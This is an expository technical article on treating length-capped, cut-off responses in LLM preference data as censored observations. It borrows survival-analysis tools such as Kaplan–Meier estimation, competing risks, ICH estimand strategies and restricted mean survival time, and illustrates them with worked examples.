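# Treating truncated responses as censored observations in preference learning

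## How preference data are made and where responses get cut off

Preference learning trains language models on comparisons. A developer collects two responses to the same prompt, a person or another model judges which is better, and training shifts the language model towards the kind of response that won. Some responses are cut off because the software generating them reached a length limit. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they have a well-developed theory of what can be learned from such incomplete observations. Nobody seems to have published work on how far that theory applies to preference pairs.

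Suppose a user asks why their bread dough failed to rise. Response A gives the cause as old yeast or a cold kitchen and finishes in 150 words. Response B goes through the possible causes one by one, with a test for each, but stops after 500 words in the middle of a sentence: "If the yeast foams within ten minutes, then the fault lies with the". If a rater picks A, it may be because A is the better answer, or because the rater dislikes an answer with no ending and would have picked B had it run another hundred words. A verdict for B would be slightly easier to interpret, since B would have won despite being incomplete, but the missing text might have contained a serious mistake or a page of padding. In both cases, the training data will record a comparison between A and B, even though the rater saw only part of B.

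### From a verdict to a trained model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. The vocabulary includes an end token (often written EOS, for "end of sequence"), and the response is finished when the software draws it. Many systems draw only from the k most probable tokens. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) explains that the end token can then be drawn only if it is among those k. A response could in theory be any length, so developers set a length cap, which is the largest number of tokens that a response, or a prompt and response together, may have. In that paper the cap was 4,000 tokens. Response B above is a *cut-off response*, meaning that the cap stopped it before the model ended it.

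To make a preference pair, a person or a model judges two responses to the same prompt. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw a query with two responses side by side and compared them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Other datasets use a model as the judge. The public datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar used GPT-4, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). The preferred response becomes the *chosen* response and the other becomes the *rejected* one. These judgments are noisy. When participants in the 2026 study judged 75 of the comparisons a second time, they favoured the same side in only 68.0% of them.

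Because of the noise, the usual link between verdicts and quality is a probability. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. The log-odds of A winning equal the difference in scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

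A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs such a score. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs, as Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* describes. This loss is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when the rejected response scores much higher. Each response gets one score for its whole text, and the formula has no separate term for whether the response was finished. If an unfinished response is rejected, training can lower its score only through features the network detects in the text.

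The reward model is then used to train the language model, which is called the *policy* in this role. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic process in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model.

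Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs directly. Its loss, as given in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, has the Bradley–Terry form with a different score inside:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives a response, and π_ref is the probability under a reference model, usually a copy from before this training. β controls how far the trained model may move from the reference. The more the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model, the lower the loss. Hugging Face adds that in practice the loss falls mostly because the rejected response becomes less likely, rather than because the chosen one becomes more likely.

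The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which uses standard DPO to train a model that checks actions on a computer screen, sums over every token in the response, including the end token. A cut-off response has no end token unless software adds one, so its sum leaves out the log-probability of stopping.

### Three places where text goes missing

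In the bread example, the response was cut off during generation, so the missing words never existed and the rater, the reward model and the policy all work from the same fragment. Ordinary generation settings can cause this. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an open dataset of rated responses, a 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each prompt within a maximum context of 4,096 tokens. A context limit includes the prompt, so a long prompt leaves less room for the response.

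In an early preference experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) kept only story continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, cut each one at that full stop, and asked raters to pick the best of four. All four continuations therefore ended cleanly and at about the same length. Without such controls, the two responses in a pair may differ in length or stop mid-sentence, and the problems with cut-off responses come largely from this.

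Training software can also truncate one or both responses before it computes the loss, after a rater has read and compared both in full. The model then learns from shortened text, with a label based on the complete responses.

By default, the DPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for this kind of training, limits the prompt and response together to 1,024 tokens. If a sequence is longer, the trainer keeps the start and removes the end. The option to keep the end instead is due to disappear in version 2.0.0. The separate limits for prompts and responses no longer exist, and Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* advises users to filter or shorten overlong texts themselves before training. Users can also switch the combined limit off.

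With a limit of 1,024 tokens for the prompt and response together, a 200-token prompt could have a chosen response of 1,100 tokens and a rejected response of 500. The prompt and rejected response total 700 tokens, so they fit in full. The prompt and chosen response total 1,300, so truncation removes the last 276 tokens of the response, along with the end token. If the prompt had 1,024 tokens or more, nothing would remain of either response.

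Pairs this uneven are common in real data. In the preference data for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, the 80th percentile of the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses is 538 tokens in the GPT-judged part and 564 in the other part. In about one pair in five, the chosen response is longer by more than half of TRL's default limit. Olmo's developers may not have trained with that default, but using it on similar data would often cut the chosen response and leave the rejected one whole.

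In March 2026, TRL maintainer albertvillanova (2026) proposed in *Remove truncation_mode from DPO* that the library stop offering a choice of which end to cut. Another maintainer, Quentin Gallouédec, checked five other codebases and found that cutting off the end was the norm. OpenRLHF, one of the five, also sets the last remaining token to an end token, so the truncated response looks as if the model had finished it there.

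Finally, someone may delete the whole pair. TRL's DPO and reward-model trainers both have a default limit of 1,024 tokens, but the DPO trainer cuts off the ends of long responses, while the reward-model trainer discards a pair if either response exceeds the limit. Axolotl, another codebase in Gallouédec's comparison, also drops overlong pairs for DPO. Gallouédec thought dropping made more sense than cutting, and the maintainers kept the setting partly so that they could add a "drop" option later.

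Researchers also delete pairs by hand when a response reached the length cap during generation. *Q-Reflector* includes a pair only if both responses are complete and correctly formatted. The memory study excluded 151 of 972 judgments for "incomplete response pairs", failed attention checks and other faults. The effect of each of these losses on the fitted scores depends on which of the two responses it affects.

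### Censored or truncated

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. If a patient is still alive at the end of a five-year trial, we don't know her survival time, but we know it is more than five years. Statisticians call such an observation *right-censored*.

In the notation of *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data* (2025), T is the time of the event and C is the time observation stops. The data contain only the smaller value, Y = min(T, C), and an indicator Δ that equals 1 if the event came first and 0 otherwise. For the patient, Y is five years and Δ is 0.

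A length cap fits this notation closely. Let T be the number of tokens the response would have had, let C be the cap, and let Δ be 1 if the response has an end token and 0 otherwise. A response that hits a cap of 512 has Y = 512 and Δ = 0. This is Type I censoring, because the developer knows C for every response, including those that finished early. When the cap also covers the prompt, C is the cap minus the prompt's length, so it varies between prompts but is still known. Survival models can be used for quantities other than time, such as token counts. Chen (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* that the same models can predict how many newspapers a shop should stock. However, T, C and Δ describe the length of a response, not the quality that the rater judges.

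*Statistical truncation*, by contrast, means that cases outside some range do not appear in the data at all. If a researcher collects survival times from death certificates issued before a certain date, patients still alive on that date have no row in the file, not even one that reads "more than five years", and the file does not show how many such patients there are.

Machine learning uses "truncated" differently from statistics. To truncate a text is to cut it short, and a "truncated response" is one that hit the length cap. A statistician would call that response censored, because it is in the dataset and its full length is at least the length recorded there. A filter that deletes every overlong pair does truncate the dataset in the statistical sense, although most machine-learning authors would just call it filtering. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in model output,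 has an appendix on "truncation filtering", which means leaving out the responses that hit the cap. A statistician would say that this step removes the censored observations and produces a truncated sample.

The distinction matters in practice because a censored observation still carries information. Chen gives the example of coma patients who have not yet woken up. An analyst who drops them may be dropping exactly those whose highly abnormal brain activity makes them much less likely to wake. But the analyst needs Δ to use this information. A developer who deletes overlong pairs can at least count them first. Forcing an end token at the cut is harder to undo because it changes Δ from 0 to 1, like entering a trial's closing date as a living patient's date of death.

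### How often responses hit the cap

No public preference dataset appears to include the share of responses that were cut off, though the large ones do record response lengths. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* introduces 140,000 conversations in which users voted between two models. The key fields it lists include the winner, both conversations and token counts, but not whether a response hit a length cap. *TOUMAII* (2026), a set of 4.5 million pairs for training models to call software tools, includes the mean, median, 90th and 99th percentiles and maximum length of its chosen and rejected responses. Readers cannot calculate the share of cut-off responses from these statistics.

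Work outside preference learning gives some idea of how much truncation rates vary. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) gave three models a cap of 65,536 tokens, and only 31 of 45,000 responses reached it. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) used a cap of 1,024 tokens, and in one subset 83.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers stopped mid-sentence, against 2.2% of GPT-5.2's. *LatentMD* used a cap of 7,168 tokens, which about 12–13% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses hit and none of GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. Gemini's responses to the same prompts were two to three times as long.

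For preference data, the difference in truncation rates between models matters more than the average rate. Many pairs compare two models, and if both write under the same cap, the wordier one will supply nearly all the cut-off responses. In the brand study's main task, 1,065 of the 1,107 incomplete answers came from Gemini 3 Flash. A judge comparing Gemini with GPT-5.2 under those conditions would often have been comparing an incomplete answer with a finished one.

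Raising the cap reduces the number of cut-off responses, though not always by much. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of how reliably training problems can be labeled as hard, raised the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens. The share of responses cut off fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, so most of them only needed more tokens to finish. In the coding experiments in *GVS5H* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B hit a cap of 128,000 tokens on 150 of 500 tasks, and it still hit a cap of 250,000 on 124. Some of these very long responses are probably stuck in loops. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, 31 responses reached 65,536 tokens, and 25 of them ended in an exactly repeating loop, including four that repeated a single token. It is doubtful that those 25 would have finished under any cap.

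Cut-off responses are easy to count during generation, because many model interfaces return a stop reason, and the value "length" means that the response hit the cap. If the stop reason isn't saved, they have to be guessed from the text. The collection scripts for *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) did not save stop reasons, but a later search found 110 files without closing punctuation, in a collection planned at 1,400 responses with a cap of 1,000 tokens. The paper gives the cap as the suspected cause, since Norwegian text takes more tokens per word than English, but concludes that only a rerun with a higher cap and saved stop reasons could settle the question. The choice of punctuation test can also change the count considerably. In the brand study's subset on Christmas gifts, 9.2% of Gemini's answers counted as incomplete under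 the main test, and 39.4% did under a stricter one that also counted answers ending in a colon or in closing formatting marks.

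## Whether the cut censors a response's length or its quality

A truncated response's length is right-censored in the same way as a survival time, so standard survival analysis methods work on it without modification. But raters judge quality, and the unseen part of a response can change its quality in ways it cannot change its length.

### Estimating length

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's responses would finish within 256 tokens if none were cut off. She has five responses. Three finished, at 100, 200 and 300 tokens. The other two were cut off at 150 and 250 tokens because their long prompts left no more room.

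She could drop the two cut-off responses, which leaves two of three within 256 tokens, a share of 0.667. Or she could count all five as finished where they stopped, which puts four of five within 256 tokens, a share of 0.8. Both methods make the model's responses look shorter than they would be without a limit. Long responses are more likely to hit a limit, so dropping the cut-off ones removes mostly long ones, and counting them as finished records each at less than its full length.

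The usual solution dates from 1958, when Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, set out the estimator that now has their names. It multiplies together the chances of getting past each length at which some response finished:

share finished by t = 1 − ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), taken over all finishing lengths up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of responses that finish at that length, and nᵢ is the number still running just before it. The calculation for the five responses is as follows.

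| Tokens | What happens | Still running just before | Factor | Estimated share finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one finishes | 5 | 4/5 | 0.200 |
| 150 | the limit stops one | 4 | none | 0.200 |
| 200 | one finishes | 3 | 2/3 | 0.467 |
| 250 | the limit stops one | 2 | none | 0.467 |
| 300 | one finishes | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |

At 256 tokens the estimate is 1 − (4/5 × 2/3) = 0.467. The response cut off at 150 tokens counts among the five running at 100 tokens and then leaves the calculation. In effect, the estimator splits that response's one-fifth share equally among the three that ran longer, and uses their endings in place of its unobserved one.

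Dropping incomplete observations can cause a much larger error than it does here. In an example from the 1958 paper, a laboratory tests 100 items for two years and another 1,000 for one year. After a year, 280 of the 1,100 items (0.255) are still working, and 15 of the 30 survivors in the smaller group last a second year. The estimated two-year survival is 0.255 × 0.5, or about 0.127. An analyst who ignored the 250 items still working when their one-year test ended would get 15 out of 850, or 0.018, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result".

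Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length*, tested the Kaplan–Meier estimator on the Helpfulness dataset of multi-turn chatbot conversations. The last reply in each conversation was the response, and everything before it was the prompt. Nagpal simulated truncation by cutting the reply off where the prompt and reply together exceeded 512 tokens. The dataset contains the full replies, so the true share shorter than 256 tokens was known to be 0.491. On the test split, Kaplan–Meier gave 0.466, dropping the cut-off replies gave 0.653, and counting them as finished gave 0.598. On the training split, the three estimates were 0.480, 0.601 and 0.527.

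The Kaplan–Meier estimate was the most accurate both times, but slightly low each time. This could be chance, or conversations with long histories may tend to have shorter final replies. That would violate the estimator's main assumption, which is that the point where observation stops is independent of the length the response would have had. Kaplan and Meier warn that this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny". When the prompt and response share a context window, the limit on the response depends on the prompt, and a user who pastes in a long document may want a long summary or a one-word answer.

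Developers can check this more easily than most medical researchers can, because they know the limit for every response. They can group responses by limit and compare the groups, as Kaplan and Meier suggest. They can also take only the responses with a limit of at least 256 tokens and count how many finished within 256. This "reduced-sample" estimate doesn't need the product formula, but it discards data and would still mislead if prompts that left little room drew systematically different responses.

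### Below the cap and beyond it

Many developers give every response the same cap. No response is then cut off before the cap, so Kaplan–Meier gives the same result as counting the share of responses that have finished. If 400 of 1,000 responses finish within 256 tokens and 200 hit a cap of 512, the share finished by 256 tokens is 0.4. Removing the 200 cut-off responses from the denominator would wrongly raise it to 0.5.

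The data give almost no information about response lengths beyond the cap. If 20% of responses are still running at 512 tokens, the share still running at 1,000 could be anywhere from zero to 20%. The mean length is then undefined too. Kaplan and Meier illustrate this with eight items, the last of which is no longer observed after 12.1 months. The estimated mean lifetime is 7.18 months if that item failed immediately afterwards and 7.76 if it lasted until 14.3 months. They mention that the data can instead support an estimate of the mean lifetime up to a chosen limit. For a limit of ten months, that estimate is 6.63 months.

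A developer also can't safely extrapolate from the lengths below the cap. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 15,000 responses with a median length of 463 tokens, and 99% of them were no longer than about 2,000. Six ran to the cap of 65,536. A smooth curve fitted to the lengths up to 2,000 tokens would hardly have predicted those six. If a response is stuck in a permanent loop, its length is infinite, and so is the average length.

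### Quality can fall after the cut

A survival time can only grow after observation stops. Similarly, Chen, Bang and Hoch (2024) note in *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* that a patient's full medical cost will almost always be at least the cost observed when follow-up stopped.

Response quality has no such floor. Response B in the bread example stopped at "If the yeast foams within ten minutes, then the fault lies with the". If the next words were "temperature of your kitchen", the advice would be useful. If the next word were "yeast", the advice would be backwards, since foaming shows that the yeast is alive. Write V(C) for the quality of the part before the cut and V for the quality of the whole response. Then

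V = V(C) + R,

where R is the *remainder value*, meaning what the unseen part would have added to the response's quality or taken from it. For survival times, the corresponding remainder is always positive. For responses R can be negative, so the visible quality is not a lower bound on the final quality.

Whether the cut censors length or quality matters when comparing two responses. Suppose one finished at 300 tokens and a cap stopped the other at 512. The second is certainly longer, but even if its visible part is better than the whole of the first, it may still have been the worse response, because the missing part could have lowered its quality.

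Cutting a response short sometimes has no effect on its correctness score. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a study of language-model memory, scored the first 40, 128 and 256 tokens of the same outputs from five additional models. Every output had the same correctness score at 40 tokens as at 256. On one set of questions, 248 of 348 outputs from Gemma 4 26B-A4B hit the 40-token limit and only 60 hit the 256-token limit, but 84 answers were correct at both limits. The outputs that finished only under the longer limit still failed on content or format.

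Code can also be complete well before the model stops writing. In *GVS5H*, 150 of Qwen3.8-27B's 500 runs hit the cap, but only 35 contained no code. Many of the capped runs already had a complete solution earlier in the output or reasoning. For these runs, R is close to zero if judged by correctness, although a human rater might well have objected to the extra text.

### Outcomes that accumulate

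Quality-adjusted survival is a closer medical analogy than survival time. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events*, define a patient's quality-adjusted lifetime up to time u as

Q(u) = ∫₀ᵘ q(t) dt,

where q(t) is a weight for the patient's health at time t. The weight is usually between 0, equivalent to death, and 1, perfect health. Two years at 1 followed by three years at 0.6 come to 3.8 quality-adjusted years. Total medical cost has the same form, with spending per month in place of q(t). For a response, t would count tokens and q(t) would be the value that the text at that point adds, which could be negative. The quality of the whole response is then Q(T), where T is its full length, and a rater who sees a cut-off response sees only Q(C).

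Even if a study stops following patients at random times, the censoring becomes informative when the analyst measures cost or quality instead of survival time. Liu and Chen call this "induced informative censoring". Etzioni, Feuer and colleagues (1999), in *On the use of survival analysis techniques to estimate medical care costs*, explain it with patients whose care costs either $1 or $10 a month.

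A cheap patient and an expensive patient will both live 40 months, and the study stops following both at 20 months. On the time scale they are identical, so the timing of the cut carries no information about how long either will live. On the cost scale, observation stops at $20 of a final $40 for the cheap patient and at $200 of a final $400 for the expensive one. A low cost at the cut goes with a low final cost, because each patient's spending rate determines both.

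Because of this, applying the Kaplan–Meier estimator to costs overestimates them. At each cost, the estimator treats the patients still under observation as representative of everyone who would have reached that cost. But nobody in the simulation lives longer than 60 months, so a $1-a-month patient can never cost more than $60. Above $60, all the patients under observation cost $10 a month, and the estimator uses them to fill in the missing costs of $1-a-month patients who left observation at $20 or $30.

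Etzioni and colleagues simulated 1,000 such patients, with survival times and censoring times drawn independently between 1 and 60 months. Kaplan–Meier estimated survival times very well but substantially overestimated costs. The correlation between cost at censoring and final cost was 0.56. When the two spending rates were $1 and $2 instead, it was 0.25 and the bias was slight.

Some algebra shows where the correlation comes from. Let A be a patient's constant spending rate, and let A, C and T be independent. The cost at censoring is A·C, the final cost is A·T, and

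Cov(A·C, A·T) = Var(A) · E(C) · E(T).

The covariance is positive whenever the rate varies between patients. Lin (2000) writes in *Linear regression analysis of censored medical costs* that this happens even if the underlying censoring is "purely random".

Nobody seems to have measured this effect in preference data, but the formula should carry over to responses if their quality accumulates at a steady rate. A is then value per token, which is high for a dense answer and low for a padded one. The covariance is still positive when every response has the same cap, which makes C a constant. A can be negative, but this doesn't matter because only its variance enters the formula. So the analogy with costs can hold even though the visible quality is no longer a lower bound on the full response's quality.

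Real responses don't add value at a steady rate. Among responses stopped by a common cap C, the covariance between visible and final quality is Var(V(C)) + Cov(V(C), R), where V(C) is the quality visible at the cap and R is the quality the remainder would add. This covariance is positive if the remainder is unrelated to what came before, and larger if good openings tend to have good continuations. Good openings would have to be followed by correspondingly bad continuations to cancel it.

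Preference training doesn't usually use Kaplan–Meier, but it does use two simpler methods that Liu and Chen say are generally biased for accumulated outcomes. The "all-data" method treats the total at the cut as the final total, which is roughly what happens when a dataset records a rater's judgment of a fragment as a judgment of the full response. This method underestimates costs, but for responses the direction of the bias depends on the sign of R. Complete-case analysis drops every incomplete observation, so it tends to keep patients with short survival times, much as deleting cut-off responses tends to keep short ones.

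The bias of complete-case analysis can be small when censoring is light. In *Real-World Direct Medical Costs and Clinical Outcomes of Immunotherapy and Targeted Therapy*, a study of 165 melanoma patients, follow-up had ended early for 23% of patients by 24 months. The complete cases cost €65,671 on average, close to the corrected estimate of €66,466. By 48 months, follow-up had ended early for 52.7%, and the complete-case average was €93,178, compared with a corrected estimate of €106,481.

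Dropping censored cases can distort comparisons between groups more than averages. Lin estimated how much more five years of ovarian cancer treatment cost when doctors first found the cancer at a distant stage, after it had spread widely, than when they found it at a local stage. The estimated difference was $736 in a complete-case analysis and $4,527 in a weighted analysis of monthly costs. This result is more worrying for preference data than errors in averages, because preference data consist entirely of comparisons.

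No correction can recover value that comes after the longest follow-up in the data. Lin points out that if no patient stays in the study for τ years, costs over that period can't be estimated without strong assumptions. Liu and Chen restrict their analysis to a fixed horizon for the same reason. If every response is capped at 512 tokens, the dataset has no evidence of what text after token 512 is worth. The missing part may also differ from the visible part, as in medicine, where costs often rise sharply shortly before death. Responses often end with their recommendation or final answer, which truncation removes.

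### An essay that repeats itself and a proof that fails

An essay on the causes of the First World War might spend 500 words on the alliances, the naval race and the July crisis, and then 300 more restating the part about the alliances. A rater might have liked it better if a cap had stopped it after 500 words. In terms of the integral, q(t) is positive for the first 500 words and then zero or negative.

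The accumulation model handles this fairly well. The second passage on alliances is worth less only because it follows the first, and q(t) can depend on earlier text, as a patient's health this year depends on last year's illness. The model does require that accumulated value isn't lost later. This mostly holds in the essay, since the first passage still explains the alliances however often the essay returns to them. The model has more trouble with endless loops. *LatentMD* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash occasionally repeated a single character until it hit the token limit. If every repetition wastes some of the reader's time and the loop never ends, the total quality has no finite value, and the analyst again has to choose a horizon.

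A proof is a worse fit. Suppose a model tries to prove that √2 + √3 is irrational. It assumes that the sum equals a rational number r, squares both sides to get 5 + 2√6 = r², and concludes that √6 = (r² − 5)/2 must be rational. These steps are correct. The last line then completes the contradiction by stating that √6 is irrational because it is the product of two irrational numbers. But a product of two irrational numbers can be rational, as in √2 × √8 = 4. A strict marker would reject the full proof, but if a cap had removed the last line, a rater would have seen a sound proof that needed one more step.

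This can be made to fit the integral by giving the last line a negative value large enough to cancel everything before it. Any sequence of scores can be written this way, by defining each line's value as the change in the score when that line appears. But then the value of the earlier lines is only provisional. A year of good health still counts in full if the patient dies the next year, whereas for a marker who grades proofs as valid or invalid, three correct lines count for nothing once the fourth fails.

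For answers that are simply right or wrong, it makes more sense to treat the verdict as arriving when the response finishes. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, do this with a *competing-risks* model, which medical statisticians use when patients can die of more than one cause. Here, finishing with a correct answer and finishing with an incorrect one take the place of the causes of death. At any token budget, the probabilities of having finished correctly, having finished incorrectly and still being unfinished add up to 1. A response that hits the cap counts as unfinished and gets no partial score.

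One of their examples is to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. Qwen3-8B answered correctly in one response after 1,478 tokens. In another, it miscalculated the remainder of 6,241 divided by 97, so it rejected the right answer and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing 43 when it reached the cap of 4,096 tokens. We can't tell from its working whether it would have reached 97 or made a similar mistake.

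Jiang and colleagues fitted the model to ten responses to each of 1,400 competition mathematics questions from each of ten model configurations. In every configuration, the rate of correct finishes among responses still running rose early and then declined. In five of the ten, the rate of incorrect finishes eventually exceeded it. For those five, a response still running late in the budget is more likely to finish wrong than right over the next stretch of tokens, even if most early finishes were correct.

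## What a comparison of cut-off responses should estimate

A rater who prefers a finished answer to a better but unfinished one may or may not have made a mistake. It depends on what the developer wanted to find out. Statisticians define bias as

bias = (average estimate over many repetitions of the study) − (the quantity the study is meant to estimate).

The quantity after the minus sign is the *estimand*. Calling a verdict on a cut-off response biased is meaningless until the developer has chosen an estimand.

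### One trial with two correct answers

*Lilly's triple agonist, retatrutide, delivered powerful weight loss* (Eli Lilly, 2026) gives two results for the same dose of an obesity drug in the same 80-week trial. Patients on the highest dose would have lost an average of 28.3% of their weight, against 2.2% on placebo, if everyone had stayed on their assigned treatment and avoided prohibited weight-loss treatments. Regardless of whether people kept to their treatment, the figures were 25.0% and 3.9%. The company led with 28.3%, while *Ozempic Rival Delivers 25% Weight Loss at Highest Dose* (Öz, 2026) reported the lower figure. Both are correct, but a patient determined to keep taking the drug would want the first, and a health service deciding whether to pay for it would probably want the second.

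*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) argues that analysing patients by the treatment they were assigned correctly measures the effect of being assigned a drug, and is biased only as an estimate of the effect if everybody had followed the protocol. This is a reply to the common objection among researchers that such an analysis makes a drug's effect look too small because some patients stop taking it.

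### Is a length cap an intercurrent event?

The usual vocabulary for these choices comes from *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). ICH sets common standards for drug trials, and regulators in Europe, the United States and China have implemented the guideline. Researchers who follow it specify the treatments, the population, the variable they measure and the summary they use to compare groups. For preference data, these could be two models with their length caps, a set of prompts, the verdict on each pair, and the share of pairs each model wins.

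The researchers must also decide how to handle *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment starts and affect either what the measurements mean or whether they exist. Examples are stopping the drug, taking another one, and dying. If the trial ends while a patient is still alive, ICH instead treats the patient's later measurements as missing data.

How to treat a length cap depends on whether the product will have one. If the product will have no cap, the cap is an accident of data collection and the rest of the response is missing data. If the product will have the same cap, users will run into it too, so it makes more sense to treat hitting the cap as an intercurrent event.

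The boundary between a value that nobody measured and one that doesn't exist is unclear even in medicine. Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, a request for clarification, that a dead patient has no blood pressure, whereas a patient who missed an appointment had one that nobody measured. A cut-off response is more like the missed appointment, because a developer who still has the model can resume generation from the last token with the same settings, and the continuation will be a fair sample of what the model might have written without the cap.

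### Who wins under each strategy

ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events. The translation to preference pairs below is an extrapolation from medicine.

Suppose a user wants a Python program that adds up monthly spending from a bank's file. The file has duplicate rows and lists refunds as purchases. Response A finishes after 200 tokens. Its program runs but ignores both problems, so its totals are too high. Response B would have taken 640 tokens and given the right totals. Its first function reads the file and corrects the refunds, its second removes duplicates, and its third adds up each month's spending and prints the totals. A cap of 512 tokens stops B just before the third function, so the program prints nothing.

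| Strategy | What the verdict should reflect | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | Both responses, had there been no cap | B |
| Composite | Hitting the cap counts as failure | A |
| While on treatment | The merits of the text up to the cut | Probably B |
| Treatment policy | The responses as delivered, however they ended | Probably A |
| Principal stratum | Only pairs in which both would finish under the cap | Neither, since the pair drops out |
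| Common length, 200 tokens | The first 200 tokens of each | A |
| Common length, 512 tokens | The first 512 tokens of each | Probably B |

The last two rows are not from ICH. They adapt an idea from survival analysis, described below.

**The hypothetical strategy** needs a precise scenario. ICH gives the example of a patient who "does not take additional medication", which could mean that none was available or that the patient didn't need any. Similarly, "if B had finished" could mean that B continued to 640 tokens, or that the model knew about the cap and wrote a more compact program. The table assumes the first. Under the second, nobody knows which response would win, because the compact program doesn't exist.

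Some responses, such as those stuck in a loop, would never finish under any cap. Hernán and colleagues object to hypothetical estimands that depend on something that can never happen, such as a looping response finishing. But ICH allows different strategies for different events, so a developer could count loops as failures and ask how ordinary cut-off responses would have ended.

**The composite strategy** needs no guess about the missing text. Developers do something similar in reinforcement learning when they reward only finished responses. But "failure" may not be a fair description of a cut-off response. ICH says that a score for failure should reflect the patient's actual lack of benefit, so death might get a different score from stopping a drug. Many of the capped coding runs described earlier already contained a complete solution, so scoring them as worthless would be too harsh.

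*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a protocol for comparing how models reason in different languages, keeps truncated outputs in the analysis and counts most abnormal endings as failures. It separately records when a model uses up its reasoning budget, and does not count this in itself as a failure if a rule fixed in advance still produces a valid answer.

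**While on treatment and treatment policy** can use the same text but differ in what the rater is asked. A rater told to ignore the missing ending would probably choose B, since its two functions fix problems that A overlooks. A rater asked which response is more useful as it stands would probably choose A, which at least prints some totals. If a dataset's raters had no instructions about unfinished text, their verdicts probably mix the two kinds of judgment.

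Hernán and colleagues argue that "while on treatment" describes what to do with the data, and so is an estimator rather than an estimand. Their objection seems less of a problem for text, because we can sensibly ask a rater how good a fragment is, though it is less clear who would need the answer.

Treatment policy has a different limitation. ICH says it generally can't be used for events such as death, because later measurements don't exist. Whether the same problem arises with cut-off responses depends on the variable. If the variable is the quality of the finished program, B has no value to record. If it is the usefulness of whatever the user receives, every response has a value. The cap then becomes part of the treatment, and the comparison is between two models that each have a 512-token cap.

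**The principal stratum** is easier to observe here than in medicine. In a trial, it might consist of patients who would survive on either treatment, but each patient gets only one, so nobody can tell who belongs. ICH warns that comparing the actual survivors in the two groups doesn't solve this, since they may be different kinds of people. A preference pair contains both responses, so the developer can see whether both finished. If the estimand is the verdict among pairs in which both responses finished, deleting the other pairs gives the right sample.

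That holds only for the particular responses drawn. One response from each model isn't enough to identify the prompts on which both would reliably finish. Hernán and colleagues also raise a practical objection in the case of patients, which is that the people making decisions can't tell in advance who is in the stratum. Similarly, when a user types a prompt, the developer doesn't yet know whether the response will fit.

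### Comparing at a common length

*Restricted mean survival time* is the average time patients survive up to a chosen horizon. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as

E[min(T, t*)] = ∫₀^t* S(t) dt,

where T is survival time, t* is the horizon and S(t) is the share of patients still alive at time t. With a horizon of five years, a patient who dies after two years contributes two and a patient who lives for twenty contributes five. This is the mean up to a chosen limit that Kaplan and Meier mentioned. For the five responses in the earlier Kaplan–Meier table, the estimated share still running is 1 up to 100 tokens, 0.8 from there to 200, and 0.533 from there to 300. The restricted mean length at 256 tokens is therefore 100 + 80 + 30, or about 210 tokens.

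The equivalent for quality is the value of a response's first t* tokens, or of the whole response if it finished sooner. If t* is no greater than the cap, this value doesn't depend on unseen text.

It does depend heavily on t*, which Royston and Parmar say must be made explicit. They mention surgery that raises the short-term risk of death but benefits the patients who survive it. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* notes that when two survival curves cross like this, the difference in restricted means can change sign. The win ratio, which compares patients in pairs, also depends on the length of follow-up. In the coding example, A has a working program at 200 tokens while B has only begun to process the file, but B has probably overtaken it by 512. A short common length tends to favour answers that get to the point early.

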